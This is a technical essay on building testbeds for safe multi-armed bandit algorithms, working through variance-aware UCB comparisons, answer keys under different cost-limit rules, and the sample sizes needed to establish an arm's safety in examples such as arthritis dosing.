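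Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the most likely way for a large loss to occur is for the best arm to do badly in its first few pulls and then rarely be tried again. They study two arms with normally distributed rewards and an algorithm whose exploration bonus is calculated from an assumed variance. If that variance is correct, the expected number of pulls of the worse arm grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, it grows at least nearly as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. If the true variance is 16 times the assumed one, as with a true standard deviation of 0.40 and an assumed one of 0.10, the growth is close to proportional.

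Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. For algorithms that minimise average regret, the chance of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, even when the assumed variance is correct. Doubling the amount of exploration makes it fall about as fast as 1/x². It also raises regret in ordinary runs, because the algorithm wastes pulls on low-variance arms, as UCB does with D.

*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) uses a two-arm problem in which the best arm is noisy. That arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the other always gives 0.495. A single pull reveals the second arm's mean, but the first would need 90,000 pulls for the 0.005 gap between the means to equal three standard errors. A testbed in which only the bad arms are noisy leaves out this kind of problem and will tend to favour algorithms that explore too little.

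### Wolf's comparison of eight algorithms

To find when variance-aware algorithms do better than classical ones, Wolf ran eight algorithms on three problems, each with two arms and 0-or-1 rewards, for a million rounds and 100 runs. Wolf fixed the random seeds, and also swapped the order of the arms so that an algorithm couldn't benefit from always breaking ties in favour of the first arm.

| Scenario | Mean rewards | Variances | Pulls of each arm for three standard errors |
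|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.160 and 0.090 | 225 |
| Narrow gap, "low variance" | 0.895 and 0.90 | 0.094 and 0.090 | about 66,000 |
| Narrow gap, "high variance" | 0.89 and 0.895 | 0.098 and 0.094 | about 69,000 |

Wolf tested five algorithms besides UCB, UCB-V and UCB-Tuned. Explore-then-commit pulls every arm a fixed number of times and then stays with the one that did best. Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds. EUCBV, from *Efficient-UCBV* (Mukherjee, Naveen and colleagues, 2017), uses variance estimates to eliminate arms. UCB-Improved also eliminates arms but ignores variance. PAC-UCB modifies UCB-V so that the bonus depends on an arm's own pull count rather than on time, and Wolf classes it as not variance-aware.

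| Algorithm | Regret, wide gap | Regret, "low variance" | Regret, "high variance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, best length | 10 | 151 | 171 |
| UCB-Tuned | 31 | 212 | 226 |
| UCB-V | 110 | 347 | 368 |
| PAC-UCB | 100 | 396 | 417 |
| EUCBV | 48 | 461 | 476 |
| Epsilon-greedy, best reported setting | 423 | 362 | 302 |
| UCB | 238 | 1,127 | 1,173 |
| UCB-Improved | 32,500 | 2,525 | 2,450 |

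Wolf concludes that variance-aware methods excel when the gap is small and uncertainty is high, but the scenarios can't support the part about high uncertainty. The two arms' variances sum to 0.184 in the "low variance" scenario and 0.192 in the "high variance" one, a difference of only about 4%. The results are also similar, with UCB's regret 5.3 times UCB-Tuned's in the first and 5.2 times in the second. The noisiest arm in the study, with a variance of 0.16, is in the wide-gap scenario, which Wolf describes as having low variance. In that scenario, UCB's regret is 7.8 times UCB-Tuned's.

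In the study, UCB-Tuned beat UCB in all three scenarios, and a narrow gap raised the regret of both. It is less clear how much estimating the variance helped UCB-Tuned. Even if it had used its variance ceiling of ¼ for every arm instead, its bonus would have been about 2.8 times smaller than UCB's. PAC-UCB also beat UCB comfortably, and it had lower regret than the variance-aware EUCBV in both narrow-gap scenarios. Testing a version of UCB with a smaller fixed bonus would have helped to separate the effect of estimating the variance from the effect of shrinking the bonus.

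EUCBV's results show how much a ranking can depend on the testbed. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that it significantly outperformed popular UCB variants and Thompson sampling, but in Wolf's runs its regret was 1.6 to 2.2 times that of UCB-Tuned. In the narrow-gap scenarios, UCB-Improved did no better than picking arms at random, which would give a regret of 2,500. Wolf had changed the algorithm to pull one arm per round, so this may not be a fair test of the original.

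### The best amount of exploration changes with the gap

Explore-then-commit had the lowest regret in every scenario, but only with the right exploration length, which differed between scenarios. With a wide gap, the best length was 100 pulls of each arm. With a narrow gap, it was 10,000, which would have raised the regret in the wide-gap scenario from 10 to 1,000. In the "high variance" scenario, the regret was 2,150 with ten exploratory pulls and 500 with 100,000. Wolf acknowledges that someone who doesn't know the gap can't choose the length reliably. A comparison therefore has to report how the tester chose it.

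The winning figures for the narrow gaps also look too good. After 10,000 pulls of each arm in the "low variance" scenario, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. The worse arm should look better in about 12% of runs, and each wrong commitment should add another 4,900 to the regret. This gives an expected regret of around 650, well above the reported 151. Perhaps Wolf's implementation commits less strictly than the description suggests. The lead over UCB-Tuned is also less than one standard error in both narrow-gap scenarios, so it could easily be chance.

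### Tests in which the noise really changes

Izri and colleagues varied the noise much more widely. Their simulated problems had 20 arms, and each reward combined two normally distributed scores with means between 0 and 1. The scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 in the quiet version and 2 to 4 in the noisy version. In the mixed version, the standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4 for half the arms and 2 to 4 for the other half. They averaged their results over 50 runs of 20,000 rounds each, or 40,000 for the mixed version.

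| Algorithm | Regret, quiet arms | Regret, noisy arms | Regret, mixed arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,006 | 1,064 | 1,373 |
| UCB-V | 777 | 3,248 | 3,729 |
| UCB-V2 | 95 | 2,323 | 851 |
| UCB-min with UCB-V2 | 93 | 958 | 799 |

UCB-V2, a more recent version of UCB-V with a different bonus, had less than a tenth of UCB's regret with low-noise arms and more than twice UCB's regret with noisy ones. This is nearly the opposite of Wolf's conclusion about uncertainty. The original UCB-V gained much less from low-noise arms, as expected if most of its bonus there doesn't depend on noise.

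Izri and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-min, calculates both kinds of bonus for each arm and uses the smaller. In the mixed version, it used the variance-aware bonus for 80% to 100% of pulls of quiet arms but only 12% to 23% of pulls of noisy ones.

The noisy results need careful interpretation, because all the algorithms assumed rewards between 0 and 1, and many rewards were far outside that range. UCB's bonus was therefore too small for the noise, but UCB still did better than the variance-aware algorithms. With that much noise and only 20,000 rounds for 20 arms, extra exploration probably had too little time to make up for the reward it lost. Beta rewards avoid the mismatch because they stay between 0 and 1, but they can't reproduce noise on this scale, since no reward in that range can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

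Within that range, a designer can still isolate the effect of noise by changing one number at a time. Hou and colleagues tested their algorithm this way with 20 Beta arms. In one series, they kept every variance at 0.09 and widened the gap between the two best arms from 0.01 to about 0.06. In another, they kept the gap at 0.02 and changed only the best arm's variance. As their theory predicted, the algorithm needed fewer pulls as the gap widened in the first series and about the same number throughout the second. The equivalent series for the six-arm testbed would keep C's mean at 0.50 and raise its standard deviation in steps from 0.10, which makes C identical to D, to 0.40.

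## Assigning costs and working out the right answer

In the six-arm testbed, a pull of A, B, C or D does harm 20% of the time, a pull of E 50% and a pull of F 5%. Because A, B, C and D have the same harm rate, they can be compared on reward alone. E's higher harm rate makes the learner choose between reward and safety, a choice that is missing from some published tests.

### Four arms with the same cost

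Suppose C's mean cost were 0.28 instead of 0.20. C would still be safe, but only by 0.02, so a cautious learner would have good reason to avoid it. If the learner then pulled C less often than D, the designer couldn't tell whether it was reacting to C's noisy rewards or to its cost. Giving C and D the same cost rules out the second explanation.

The whole cost distributions have to match, because some learners respond to the variance of the costs as well as the mean. With 0-or-1 costs, matching the means is enough, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

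Even so, the learner sees separate random draws from each arm. After ten pulls of A, there is a 12% chance of at least four harmful outcomes, which would make A look unsafe. In a single run, a learner may therefore drop A and keep D because of unlucky cost draws. The designer can rely on the match only after averaging over many runs.

### A tempting arm that is unsafe

If the designer left E out, every remaining arm would be safe, and a learner that never looked at costs would finish with a spotless safety record. With E included, ordinary UCB, which looks only at rewards, would pull E in about 9,100 of the 10,000 rounds. (This estimate and the other UCB figures below assume, as before, that every average equals its true mean.)

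The unsafe arm must also have a higher mean reward than the best safe arm. If E's mean reward were 0.40, UCB would pull it fewer than 300 times because of its lower reward, regardless of its cost. A quick way to check an instance is to work out the best arm again without the costs. If the answer doesn't change, a learner can find it while ignoring costs.

A four-arm instance that Pacchiano and colleagues introduced in 2020 fails this check:

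| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fallback) | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In their 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues ran it with thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Arm 4 has the highest reward and is safe at all of them, so the limit never lowers the ideal player's reward. At the three higher thresholds, every arm is safe, so no learner can break the limit. At 0.2, arms 2 and 3 are unsafe, but both have lower rewards than arm 4. UCB would pull them about 220 times in 10,000 rounds and finish with an average cost of about 0.205, just over the limit.

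The experiment can show how regret changes with the threshold, which was its purpose. But staying within the limit is weak evidence that the algorithm would turn down an arm with a higher reward. Swapping the costs of arms 3 and 4 and setting the threshold at 0.3 would fix this. Arm 4 would then be the tempting arm, and arm 3 would be the right choice under the per-arm rule.

Zhou and Ji (2022) give a more extreme case in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*. They study problems in which similar options have similar rewards, and they limit the total cost of a run instead of the cost of each pull. One of their tests uses readings from 41 light sensors in a university building. The reward is a sensor's average reading, and the learner satisfies the limit by choosing a sensor whose reading is at least half the highest, so the brightest sensor is always safe.

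One of their algorithms broke this limit in an average of 38 rounds out of 1,000, and another never did. However, the limit is only a floor on reward. A violation is a round with a very low reward, so regret and violations both measure the same mistake, and the test can't show how an algorithm handles a conflict between reward and harm.

The arthritis data used by Chen and colleagues contain a conflict between efficacy and safety. A learner that ignored infections would settle on the unsafe 300 mg dose. Efficacy is 0.068 lower at the best safe dose, 75 mg.

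### Calculating the answer key

The six-arm testbed has a different answer under each of these three rules:

| Rule | Best play | Reward per round | Expected harmful outcomes in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-arm | A always | 0.600 | 2,000 |
| Mixture | A with probability 2/3, E with probability 1/3 | 0.667 | 3,000 |
| Observed-cost, 10% tolerance for each arm | F always | 0.300 | 500 |

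For the per-arm rule, the designer excludes E and picks the remaining arm with the highest reward. The mixture rule takes more work, but with one cost limit the designer only needs to compare single arms and pairs. When E is mixed with A, its largest permitted share is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20), or one third. The same calculation for the other pairs gives 0.647 for B with E, 0.600 for C or D with E and 0.578 for F with E.

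A problem closely related to the linear program, which Pacchiano and colleagues use in a proof, offers a way to check the result. It puts a price on harm. Moving from A to E gains 0.20 in reward and adds 0.30 in cost, so the price is 0.20/0.30, or 0.667 per unit of cost. Each arm then gets the score

reward + price × (threshold − mean cost)

A and E both score 0.667, B scores 0.637, C and D score 0.567 and F scores 0.467. If a mixture's average cost doesn't exceed the threshold, its average score is at least as high as its average reward. Its average score can't be higher than the best arm's, so no permitted mixture can earn more than 0.667.

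The Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit also shows that raising the threshold by 0.01 would let the ideal player earn about 0.0067 more per round.

The two shares are easy to mix up. Pacchiano and colleagues state them correctly in one equation but swap them later in the same proof. A designer who copied the second version would give E two thirds of the pulls, for an average cost of 0.40. The designer can catch this error by multiplying the shares by the costs.

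Under the observed-cost rule, A does harm in 20% of pulls, so it fails a 10% tolerance and only F is left. The answer changes with the tolerance. Below 5%, no arm qualifies. From 20% to just under 50%, the answer is A, and from 50% it is E.

If the tolerance applies to the learner's random choice instead of to each arm, the learner can do better than F alone by pulling A a third of the time and F the rest. This gives a 10% chance of harm and a reward of 0.40.

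The rule also matters in the arthritis testbed. Under the mixture rule with a threshold of 0.21, a learner does best by giving 75 mg to about 76% of patients and 300 mg, an unsafe dose, to the other 24%. The average efficacy is then 0.485.

### How many pulls the safety question takes

To find out whether an arm is safe, the learner compares its average cost with a fixed threshold, so only one of the two numbers is noisy. For a 0-or-1 cost with mean c and a threshold τ, asking for a difference of three standard errors gives

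n = 9c(1 − c)/(c − τ)²

| Arms | Distance from the threshold | Pulls needed |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 above | 57 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.10 below | 144 each |
| F | 0.25 below | 7 |

Settling the question for all six arms takes 640 pulls, or about 6% of the run. About 28 of the 57 pulls of E would do harm.

E's higher reward becomes clear much sooner than its danger. By the same standard, five pulls each of A and E are enough to show that E gives more reward. After ten pulls of E, there is still a 17% chance that its observed average cost is at or below the threshold, in which case a learner that trusts small samples would rate E as an excellent arm.

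A smaller safety gap could make it impossible to tell within the run whether E is safe. If E's mean cost were 0.31, the learner would need about 19,000 pulls to show that E was unsafe, but the run has only 10,000 rounds.

The arthritis data have this problem. The table applies the formula at the threshold of 0.21 and at 0.19, which Chen and colleagues also tried:

| Dose | Infection rate | Pulls needed at 0.21 | Pulls needed at 0.19 |
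|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.160 | 480 | 1,340 |
| 25 mg | 0.259 | 720 | 360 |
| 75 mg | 0.184 | 2,000 | 37,500 |
| 150 mg | 0.209 | 1,490,000 | 4,100 |
| 300 mg | 0.293 | 270 | 180 |

At 0.21, no learner could establish within 50,000 rounds that the 150 mg dose is safe. A learner would also need about 280,000 pulls of each dose to show that 75 mg is more effective than 150 mg. Splitting pulls between these doses is sensible, and it loses only 0.004 per pull of 150 mg.

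Lowering the threshold to 0.19 leaves 75 mg as the right answer but makes 150 mg unsafe by 0.019. Chen and colleagues expected more unsafe pulls and slightly more regret, and found both. The dose close to the threshold is now 75 mg, which is only 0.006 below it. A learner that must prove a dose is safe before approving it would need most of the run just to approve the correct one.

### When the threshold equals an arm's cost

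A designer might lower the six-arm testbed's threshold to make the problem stricter. The table shows what happens around A's mean cost of 0.20:

| Threshold | Per-arm answer | Mixture answer | Pulls needed to settle whether A is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A, 0.600 | 67% A, 33% E, 0.667 | 144 |
| 0.25 | A, 0.600 | 83% A, 17% E, 0.633 | 576 |
| 0.21 | A, 0.600 | 97% A, 3% E, 0.607 | 14,400 |
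| 0.20 | A, 0.600 | A, 0.600 | No number is enough |
| 0.19 | F, 0.300 | 93% A, 7% F, 0.580 | 14,400 |

With an expected cost of exactly 0.20, A is still safe by definition, but its observed average cost will be above the threshold about half the time, however many pulls the learner makes. The same is true of B, C and D because their costs are matched, so F is the only arm that is clearly safe.

The per-arm answer drops from 0.600 to 0.300 as soon as the threshold falls below 0.20, while the mixture answer barely changes. Even a rounding error can cause the drop. Standard floating-point arithmetic gives slightly less than 0.2 for 0.3 − 0.1, so a program that computed the threshold this way would mark A as unsafe and count every pull of it as a violation.

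Chen and colleagues showed that a reasonable-looking algorithm, Thompson sampling applied to safety, can perform badly when an arm's mean cost is exactly at the threshold. In each round, the algorithm draws a plausible mean cost for every arm, based on the data so far, and excludes any arm whose draw is above the threshold. An arm exactly at the threshold therefore has a substantial chance of exclusion in every round, even after thousands of pulls.

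They tested it on three arms with mean rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and mean costs equal to those rewards, in 200 runs of 10,000 rounds. At a threshold of 0.5, equal to the best safe arm's cost, regret grew in proportion to the length of the run. The growth slowed as they raised the threshold. When the margin between the threshold and that arm's cost was small, regret was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so doubling the margin cut regret to about a quarter.

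In the six-arm testbed with a threshold of 0.20, this algorithm would exclude each of A, B, C and D about half the time. If it had already learned the rewards and always pulled the best arm still available, it would lose about 0.045 per round, or 450 over the run.

Several published tests put the best arm on the boundary. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that arm 4's cost in their instance equals the lowest threshold. The best arm is also on the boundary in the four-arm comparison where Chen and colleagues found that their algorithm made far fewer unsafe pulls than two others. Their algorithm keeps an arm until the data show that it is unsafe, so putting the best arm on the boundary has little effect on its performance. One of the other two required evidence that an arm was safe before relying on it, and no amount of data could provide that evidence for the best arm.

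This may have contributed to that algorithm's poor result, but it can't explain the result of the remaining algorithm, which also treated arms as safe when their safety was uncertain. Repeating the comparison with the best arm 0.05 below the threshold would help separate the two explanations.

A designer who wants to test the boundary should include it deliberately, as one of a series of thresholds. A general comparison works better with a margin that a learner can detect within the run.

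### Arms that are both worse and unsafe

The six-arm testbed has no arm that fails on both reward and cost. Such an arm should be easy to reject, because the learner can use whichever kind of evidence arrives first. Chen and colleagues prove that how often their algorithms pull such an arm depends on the failure that is easier to detect. Their lower bound for any reliable algorithm, which assumes independent rewards and costs, adds the two kinds of evidence, so a better algorithm might need as few as half the pulls.

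They also ran two series of simulations to show that the smaller of an arm's two gaps, in reward and in cost, doesn't matter. The best arm's reward and cost were both 0.5, and so was the threshold. In the first series, one rival had a lower reward but was safer, and the other had a higher reward but was unsafe. Each rival's reward and cost differed from the best arm's by the same amount, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.40. In the second series, they made one of each rival's two gaps ten times smaller, and the results looked similar.

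This is weaker evidence than it seems. A safe arm has no safety gap, and an arm with a higher reward than the best safe arm has no reward gap. So in the first series the smaller gap was already zero for both rivals. In the second, it was zero for one and at most 0.04 for the other.

A more direct test would add a seventh arm to the six-arm testbed, with a mean reward of 0.50, a reward standard deviation of 0.10 and a mean cost of 0.50. The learner would need about 18 pulls to reject this arm on reward and about 57 to reject it on cost. The designer could then raise the arm's mean reward in steps towards A's 0.60 and see when the learner starts to reject it on cost first.

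### Linking costs to rewards

The six-arm testbed draws costs and rewards independently. In reality they may be related. For example, a patient who has a bad reaction may also stop the treatment and benefit less. Chen and colleagues note that such a link has little effect on their analysis, but all their simulations use independent draws.

A link between an arm's rewards and costs can change how often a bad arm looks good, but it doesn't change the answer keys above, which depend only on mean rewards and the distribution of costs. Suppose an arm's reward and cost are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In ten pulls, the arm has a 17% chance of giving at least seven rewards and the same chance of doing harm at most three times. If rewards and costs are independent, both happen together about 3% of the time. If the arm gives a reward exactly when it does no harm, both always happen together,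 so the arm looks both rewarding and safe 17% of the time.

To link cost and reward without changing anything else, the designer can draw the cost first and let the reward depend on it. For A, a mean reward of 0.62 after a harmless pull and 0.52 after a harmful one still averages 0.60. The difference between the two means adds some variance, so the designer has to reduce the standard deviation within each group from 0.10 to about 0.092, which gives a correlation of −0.4. B, C and D need the same correlation for the costs to match in every respect.

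### How much the costs vary

For a given mean, costs of 0 or 1 have the highest variance of any costs between 0 and 1. If A's and E's costs instead followed Beta distributions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the learner would need 9 pulls rather than 144 to show that A is safe, and 3 rather than 57 to show that E is unsafe.

Algorithms that accept only 0-or-1 outcomes would not benefit. Chen and colleagues describe a standard way to use them with other costs, in which a cost of 0.2, for example, becomes a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 0.2. This preserves the mean but brings back all the noise, so showing that A is safe would again take 144 pulls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is wasteful when the original costs vary little.

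Under the observed-cost rule, the variance can change the right answer as well as the difficulty. If A has a mean cost of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, it exceeds the threshold of 0.30 in about 16% of pulls and fails the 10% tolerance. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it exceeds the threshold in about 3% of pulls and passes. Designers therefore have to recalculate the right answer whenever they change the cost noise.

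### How much room the fallback leaves

The slack, which is the threshold minus the fallback's mean cost, determines how often a cautious learner can try untested arms. Suppose a learner using the mixture rule must assume that an untested arm does harm every time. With a threshold of 0.30 and F as the fallback, at a mean cost of 0.05, it can choose that arm with a probability of up to (0.30 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 26%. If F's mean cost were 0.25, the limit would be 7%, and at 0.29 it would be 1.4%.

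Pacchiano and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the fallback's mean reward and cost and τ is the cost threshold. For the six-arm testbed this is 0.70/0.25, or 2.8. They support the measure by showing that regret rises in their four-arm instance as they lower the threshold.

But lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 also reduces the fallback's slack from 0.8 to 0.2 and the best arm's margin from 0.6 to zero, and it makes two arms unsafe. Any of these changes could raise the regret.

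A designer can isolate the slack by raising the fallback's cost while keeping the threshold fixed. In the six-arm testbed, raising F's mean cost from 0.05 to 0.15 and then to 0.25 changes neither the per-arm answer nor the mixture answer. But it breaks the observed-cost version, because no arm meets the tolerance once F's mean cost exceeds 0.10.

Slack also matters for algorithms that have no fallback. Zhou and Ji assume only that some mixture of options has an expected cost a fixed amount below the limit, and the learner doesn't need to know which mixture. But their regret guarantee gets worse as that amount shrinks.

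### Adding a second limit

Real decisions often involve more than one kind of harm. Suppose each pull in the six-arm testbed also has a price, averaging 0.60 for arms A to D, 0.20 for E and 0.10 for F, and the average price must not exceed 0.40.

Under the per-arm rule, A to D are now too expensive and E is still too harmful, so only F is left and the best reward falls from 0.600 to 0.300. Under the mixture rule, the best play is A in 11 of every 21 rounds, E in 8 and F in 2. This mixture exactly meets both limits, and the reward falls only from 0.667 to 0.648. A second limit can therefore make the choice of rule matter far more.

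With two limits, the best mixture can need three arms, so the designer should solve the linear program instead of only checking pairs. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the regret guarantee in this case depends on the limit that leaves the fallback the least slack. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the per-arm penalty by measuring how far an arm's costs lie from the set of acceptable combinations, but they don't test this.

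### Drawing many instances from a template

An algorithm may do well on one set of numbers by chance, or because someone tuned it to them. Drawing the numbers at random helps prevent this, but completely random instances often lack the features that make the test useful.

Pacchiano and colleagues gave the fallback a mean reward and cost of zero and drew every other arm's means uniformly between 0 and 1. They used 5, 10 or 20 arms and averaged over ten instances for each setting. Since costs and rewards are independent, the chance that the arm with the highest mean reward is safe equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, reward and safety do not conflict at the optimum in about eight in ten instances. At 0.2, only two in ten have this flaw, but with five arms there is a 41% chance that the fallback is the only safe arm.

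Zhou and Ji drew both the reward function and the cost function at random for 100 points along a line. Each point is equally likely to fall above or below the limit, so the point with the highest reward is safe about half the time.

A designer can keep the conflict by starting from a template such as the six-arm testbed and varying its numbers within narrow ranges. Some of these numbers have to vary together. If A's and B's mean rewards each shift independently by up to 0.05 in either direction, B becomes the better arm in about a quarter of instances. The designer can avoid this by drawing A's mean reward and subtracting a fixed gap to get B's. A, B, C and D should also share a single random cost so that they stay matched.

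Even a narrow range of costs can make the difficulty vary widely. If the shared cost varies between 0.15 and 0.25, the number of pulls needed to show that A is safe ranges from 51 to 675. An average over instances would hide this variation, so it makes sense to record the margin for each instance and report easy and hard instances separately. The designer also has to recalculate the answer key for every draw.

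## Choosing the algorithms to compare

After fixing the rule, the rewards and the costs, the designer can choose which learners to run. The learners differ mainly in how they treat an arm that might be unsafe. In the six-arm testbed that arm is E, which earns more than any other arm but does harm half the time. The estimates below assume, as before, that every average equals its true mean.

### Why every learner has to take a chance

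Changing E's mean cost from 0.50 to 0.20 in the six-arm testbed gives a second testbed in which E is the best safe arm. Until the learner pulls E, the two testbeds produce the same data, so the learner is equally likely to pull E in both. A learner that never pulls E in the original therefore never pulls it in the second testbed either, and there it loses at least 0.20 per round.

The same argument applies to A. A learner that requires proof that an arm is safe before first pulling it always plays the fallback, F, and has a regret of 3,000 over the run. So the strict per-arm rule makes little sense in a testbed with unrelated arms, because any learner that reliably follows it will also play only F.

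The problem is much easier when the arms are related. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies actions whose expected loss and safety both depend on the same unknown parameters. Its learner, Safe-LUCB, starts with random actions from a small set that is safe for all parameter values within known bounds. It then estimates the parameters and allows any action that would be safe under every parameter value still consistent with the data.

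Suppose a drug's mean harm is m times the dose, where m is at most 1, and the threshold is 0.30. Doses up to 0.30 are known to be safe from the start. If their results show that m is at most 0.60, every dose up to 0.50 is also known to be safe, including doses that nobody has taken. In the six-arm testbed, pulling F reveals nothing about A, so this method has nothing to extrapolate from.

### Cost-blind and doubly optimistic learners

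Chen and colleagues give every arm the benefit of the doubt. After pulling each arm once, their first algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each arm, calculate the lowest mean cost that is plausible given the data, and set aside any arm for which even this figure exceeds the threshold.
2. For each remaining arm, calculate the highest plausible mean reward.
3. Pull the arm with the highest result.

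They call this doubly optimistic because both estimates favour the arm. To decide what is plausible, they use a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here d(p, q) is the average evidence that one pull gives against a rate of q when the true rate is p. After N pulls, a rate q is plausible if d(observed average, q) is at most γ/N, where γ = ln t + 3 ln ln t and t is the current round. The formula is exact for outcomes of 0 or 1 and conservative for other outcomes between 0 and 1.

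Setting the threshold to 1 switches off the first step and leaves a cost-blind learner, known as KL-UCB. This makes a better cost-blind baseline than ordinary UCB, because the safety check is then the only difference between the two learners. In 10,000 rounds, their pulls should be roughly as follows:

| Learner | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-blind | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 9,650 | 20 |
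| Doubly optimistic | 6,960 | 1,920 | 435 | 435 | 180 | 70 |

The doubly optimistic learner pulls E 180 times and does harm on about 90 of those pulls. Around 120 of the 180 come in the first 200 rounds, when E has the best rewards and the learner has too little evidence to rule it out. The rest come later, because γ grows with time and E occasionally becomes plausible again.

Neither learner distinguishes between C and D, because the formula does not account for how noisy the rewards are. Chen and colleagues say that variance-sensitive bounds such as UCB-V could improve their results.

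### How many unsafe pulls a good learner needs

It would be natural to ask for a learner that never pulls E. Chen and colleagues prove that this conflicts with doing well on every instance. Their lower bound covers any algorithm whose expected pulls of each wrong arm grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, whatever the arms' means. In long runs, such an algorithm must pull a wrong arm at least about

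ln T / (d(r, r*) + d(c, τ))

times on average. Here T is the number of rounds, r and c are the arm's mean reward and cost, r* is the best safe arm's mean reward, and τ is the threshold. The reward term counts only if r is below r*, and the cost term only if c is above τ.

The proof compares the real instance with one in which the wrong arm is the right answer. For E, this means lowering its mean cost to the threshold and leaving its rewards alone. A learner that does well in both cases has to pull E often enough to tell them apart. E earns more than A, so only the cost term counts:

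d(0.50, 0.30) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.0872

Since ln 10,000 is 9.21, the result is 9.21/0.0872, or about 106 pulls. By then the data are typically about 10,000 times more likely if the mean cost is 0.50 than if it is 0.30.

The bound describes growth over very long runs, so 106 is not a strict minimum for a run of 10,000 rounds. It also doesn't apply to a learner that always pulls F, because that learner does badly whenever another safe arm has a higher average reward. But a learner that must do well on every instance will sometimes pull E, so it can't meet a standard that allows no unsafe pulls.

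*Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends the doubly optimistic approach to linear problems like those that Amani and colleagues study, where the arms are related. The reward loss grows logarithmically, but the total constraint violation grows at a rate between log T and √T, which Chen describes as the best to expect without prior information.

### Thompson-sampling versions

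Chen and colleagues also describe two versions that use Thompson sampling for the rewards. Both draw a random score for each arm that passes the safety check and pull the arm with the highest score. For an arm with R successes in N pulls, the score comes from a Beta distribution with parameters R + 1 and N − R + 1. The scores of an arm with little data vary widely, so it sometimes scores highest and gets pulled again.

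The first version keeps the safety check described above. The second uses a Beta distribution for the arm's probability of harm, with parameters S and N − S + 1 after S harmful outcomes in N pulls. It sets the arm aside if a low percentile of that distribution exceeds the threshold. An arm with no harmful outcomes passes. Using a low percentile avoids the failure that occurs when the learner draws the safety score at random and the best arm's probability of harm is exactly at the threshold.

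The choice of percentile strongly affects the results. Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee for a share of 1/(√(8N) t ln³ t), but found that 1/(t + 1) worked better in simulations. In the six-arm testbed, the first choice allows about 200 pulls of E and the second about 85. The doubly optimistic learner pulls E 180 times, so the same algorithm could look better or worse than it depending on the percentile, and readers need to know which one a comparison used.

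In the simulations based on arthritis data, both Thompson versions did better than the original algorithm, and the second did best. Chen and colleagues warn that their 0-or-1 outcomes fit the Beta model exactly, which may have helped the Thompson versions.

The costs in the six-arm testbed give the same advantage, but the rewards don't, because they are fractions and the learner has to turn each one into a coin flip before it can count successes. The flips from C and D both succeed half the time, so this learner can't distinguish the noisy arm from the quiet one.

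### Learners that ask for evidence of safety

Pacchiano and colleagues are optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. In each round, their algorithm for separate arms calculates an upper bound on every arm's mean reward and mean cost:

upper reward = average reward + a × w

upper cost = average cost + w

w = √(2 ln(1/δ′)/N)

where δ′ is a small error probability. The learner then chooses the probabilities that maximise the upper reward while keeping the upper cost within the threshold, and draws an arm from them.

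This lets the learner try an arm it can't show to be safe, because it can show that a small chance of pulling that arm is safe on average. With F as the fallback, the chance can be as high as 26%, even if the arm does harm every time. At that rate, the learner would need about 19 rounds on average to pull each of the five unknown arms once.

The limit rises as evidence accumulates. If the upper bound on the arm's cost falls to 0.50, the learner can pull the arm 56% of the time, and at 0.30 it can pull the arm every time, without using F. A can therefore reach 100% with enough data. E has a true mean cost of 0.50, so if the bounds are valid and F is the only other arm, E's share cannot exceed 56%.

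This solves the problem only under the mixture rule. In a trial, up to 26% of patients in the early rounds would receive an untried treatment, with no guarantee that it was safe for them.

Pacchiano and colleagues' pseudocode sets w to zero for an arm with no pulls. Taken literally, this treats an untried arm's cost as known exactly. The 26% limit applies only if the designer sets the upper cost of an untried arm to 1.

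The multiplier a is 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), where c₀ is the fallback's mean cost. The reward bonus must be larger than the cost margin because pessimism about costs can rule out the best mixture. The larger bonus ensures that some permitted mixture still looks at least as good, so the learner keeps exploring.

In the six-arm testbed, the constant a is 9. With a 5% chance of failure over the run, even an arm pulled in all 10,000 rounds would have a reward bonus of about 0.50, which equals the full gap between the best and worst arms' mean rewards. Arm A would need about 3,100 pulls before the upper bound on its cost fell to 0.30. The learner would therefore explore for the whole run with these constants, so anyone who wants useful results from a run of this length needs tighter bounds and should report them.

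The learner also needs the mean cost of the fallback, F, as an input. If that cost is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues suggest pulling F until the estimate is good enough. By their formulas, this stage would take between 2,400 and 9,400 rounds on the six-arm testbed. Bounds designed for costs between 0 and 1 would shorten it, but knowing F's mean cost in advance is still a large advantage.

### Comparing learners built for different rules

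In Chen and colleagues' four-arm comparison, the doubly optimistic algorithm pulled the unsafe arm, arm 4, about 550 times. Pacchiano and colleagues' method and an earlier one from Agrawal and Devanur, both built for other rules, each pulled it at least 8,000 times. All three algorithms used bounds based on KL-UCB.

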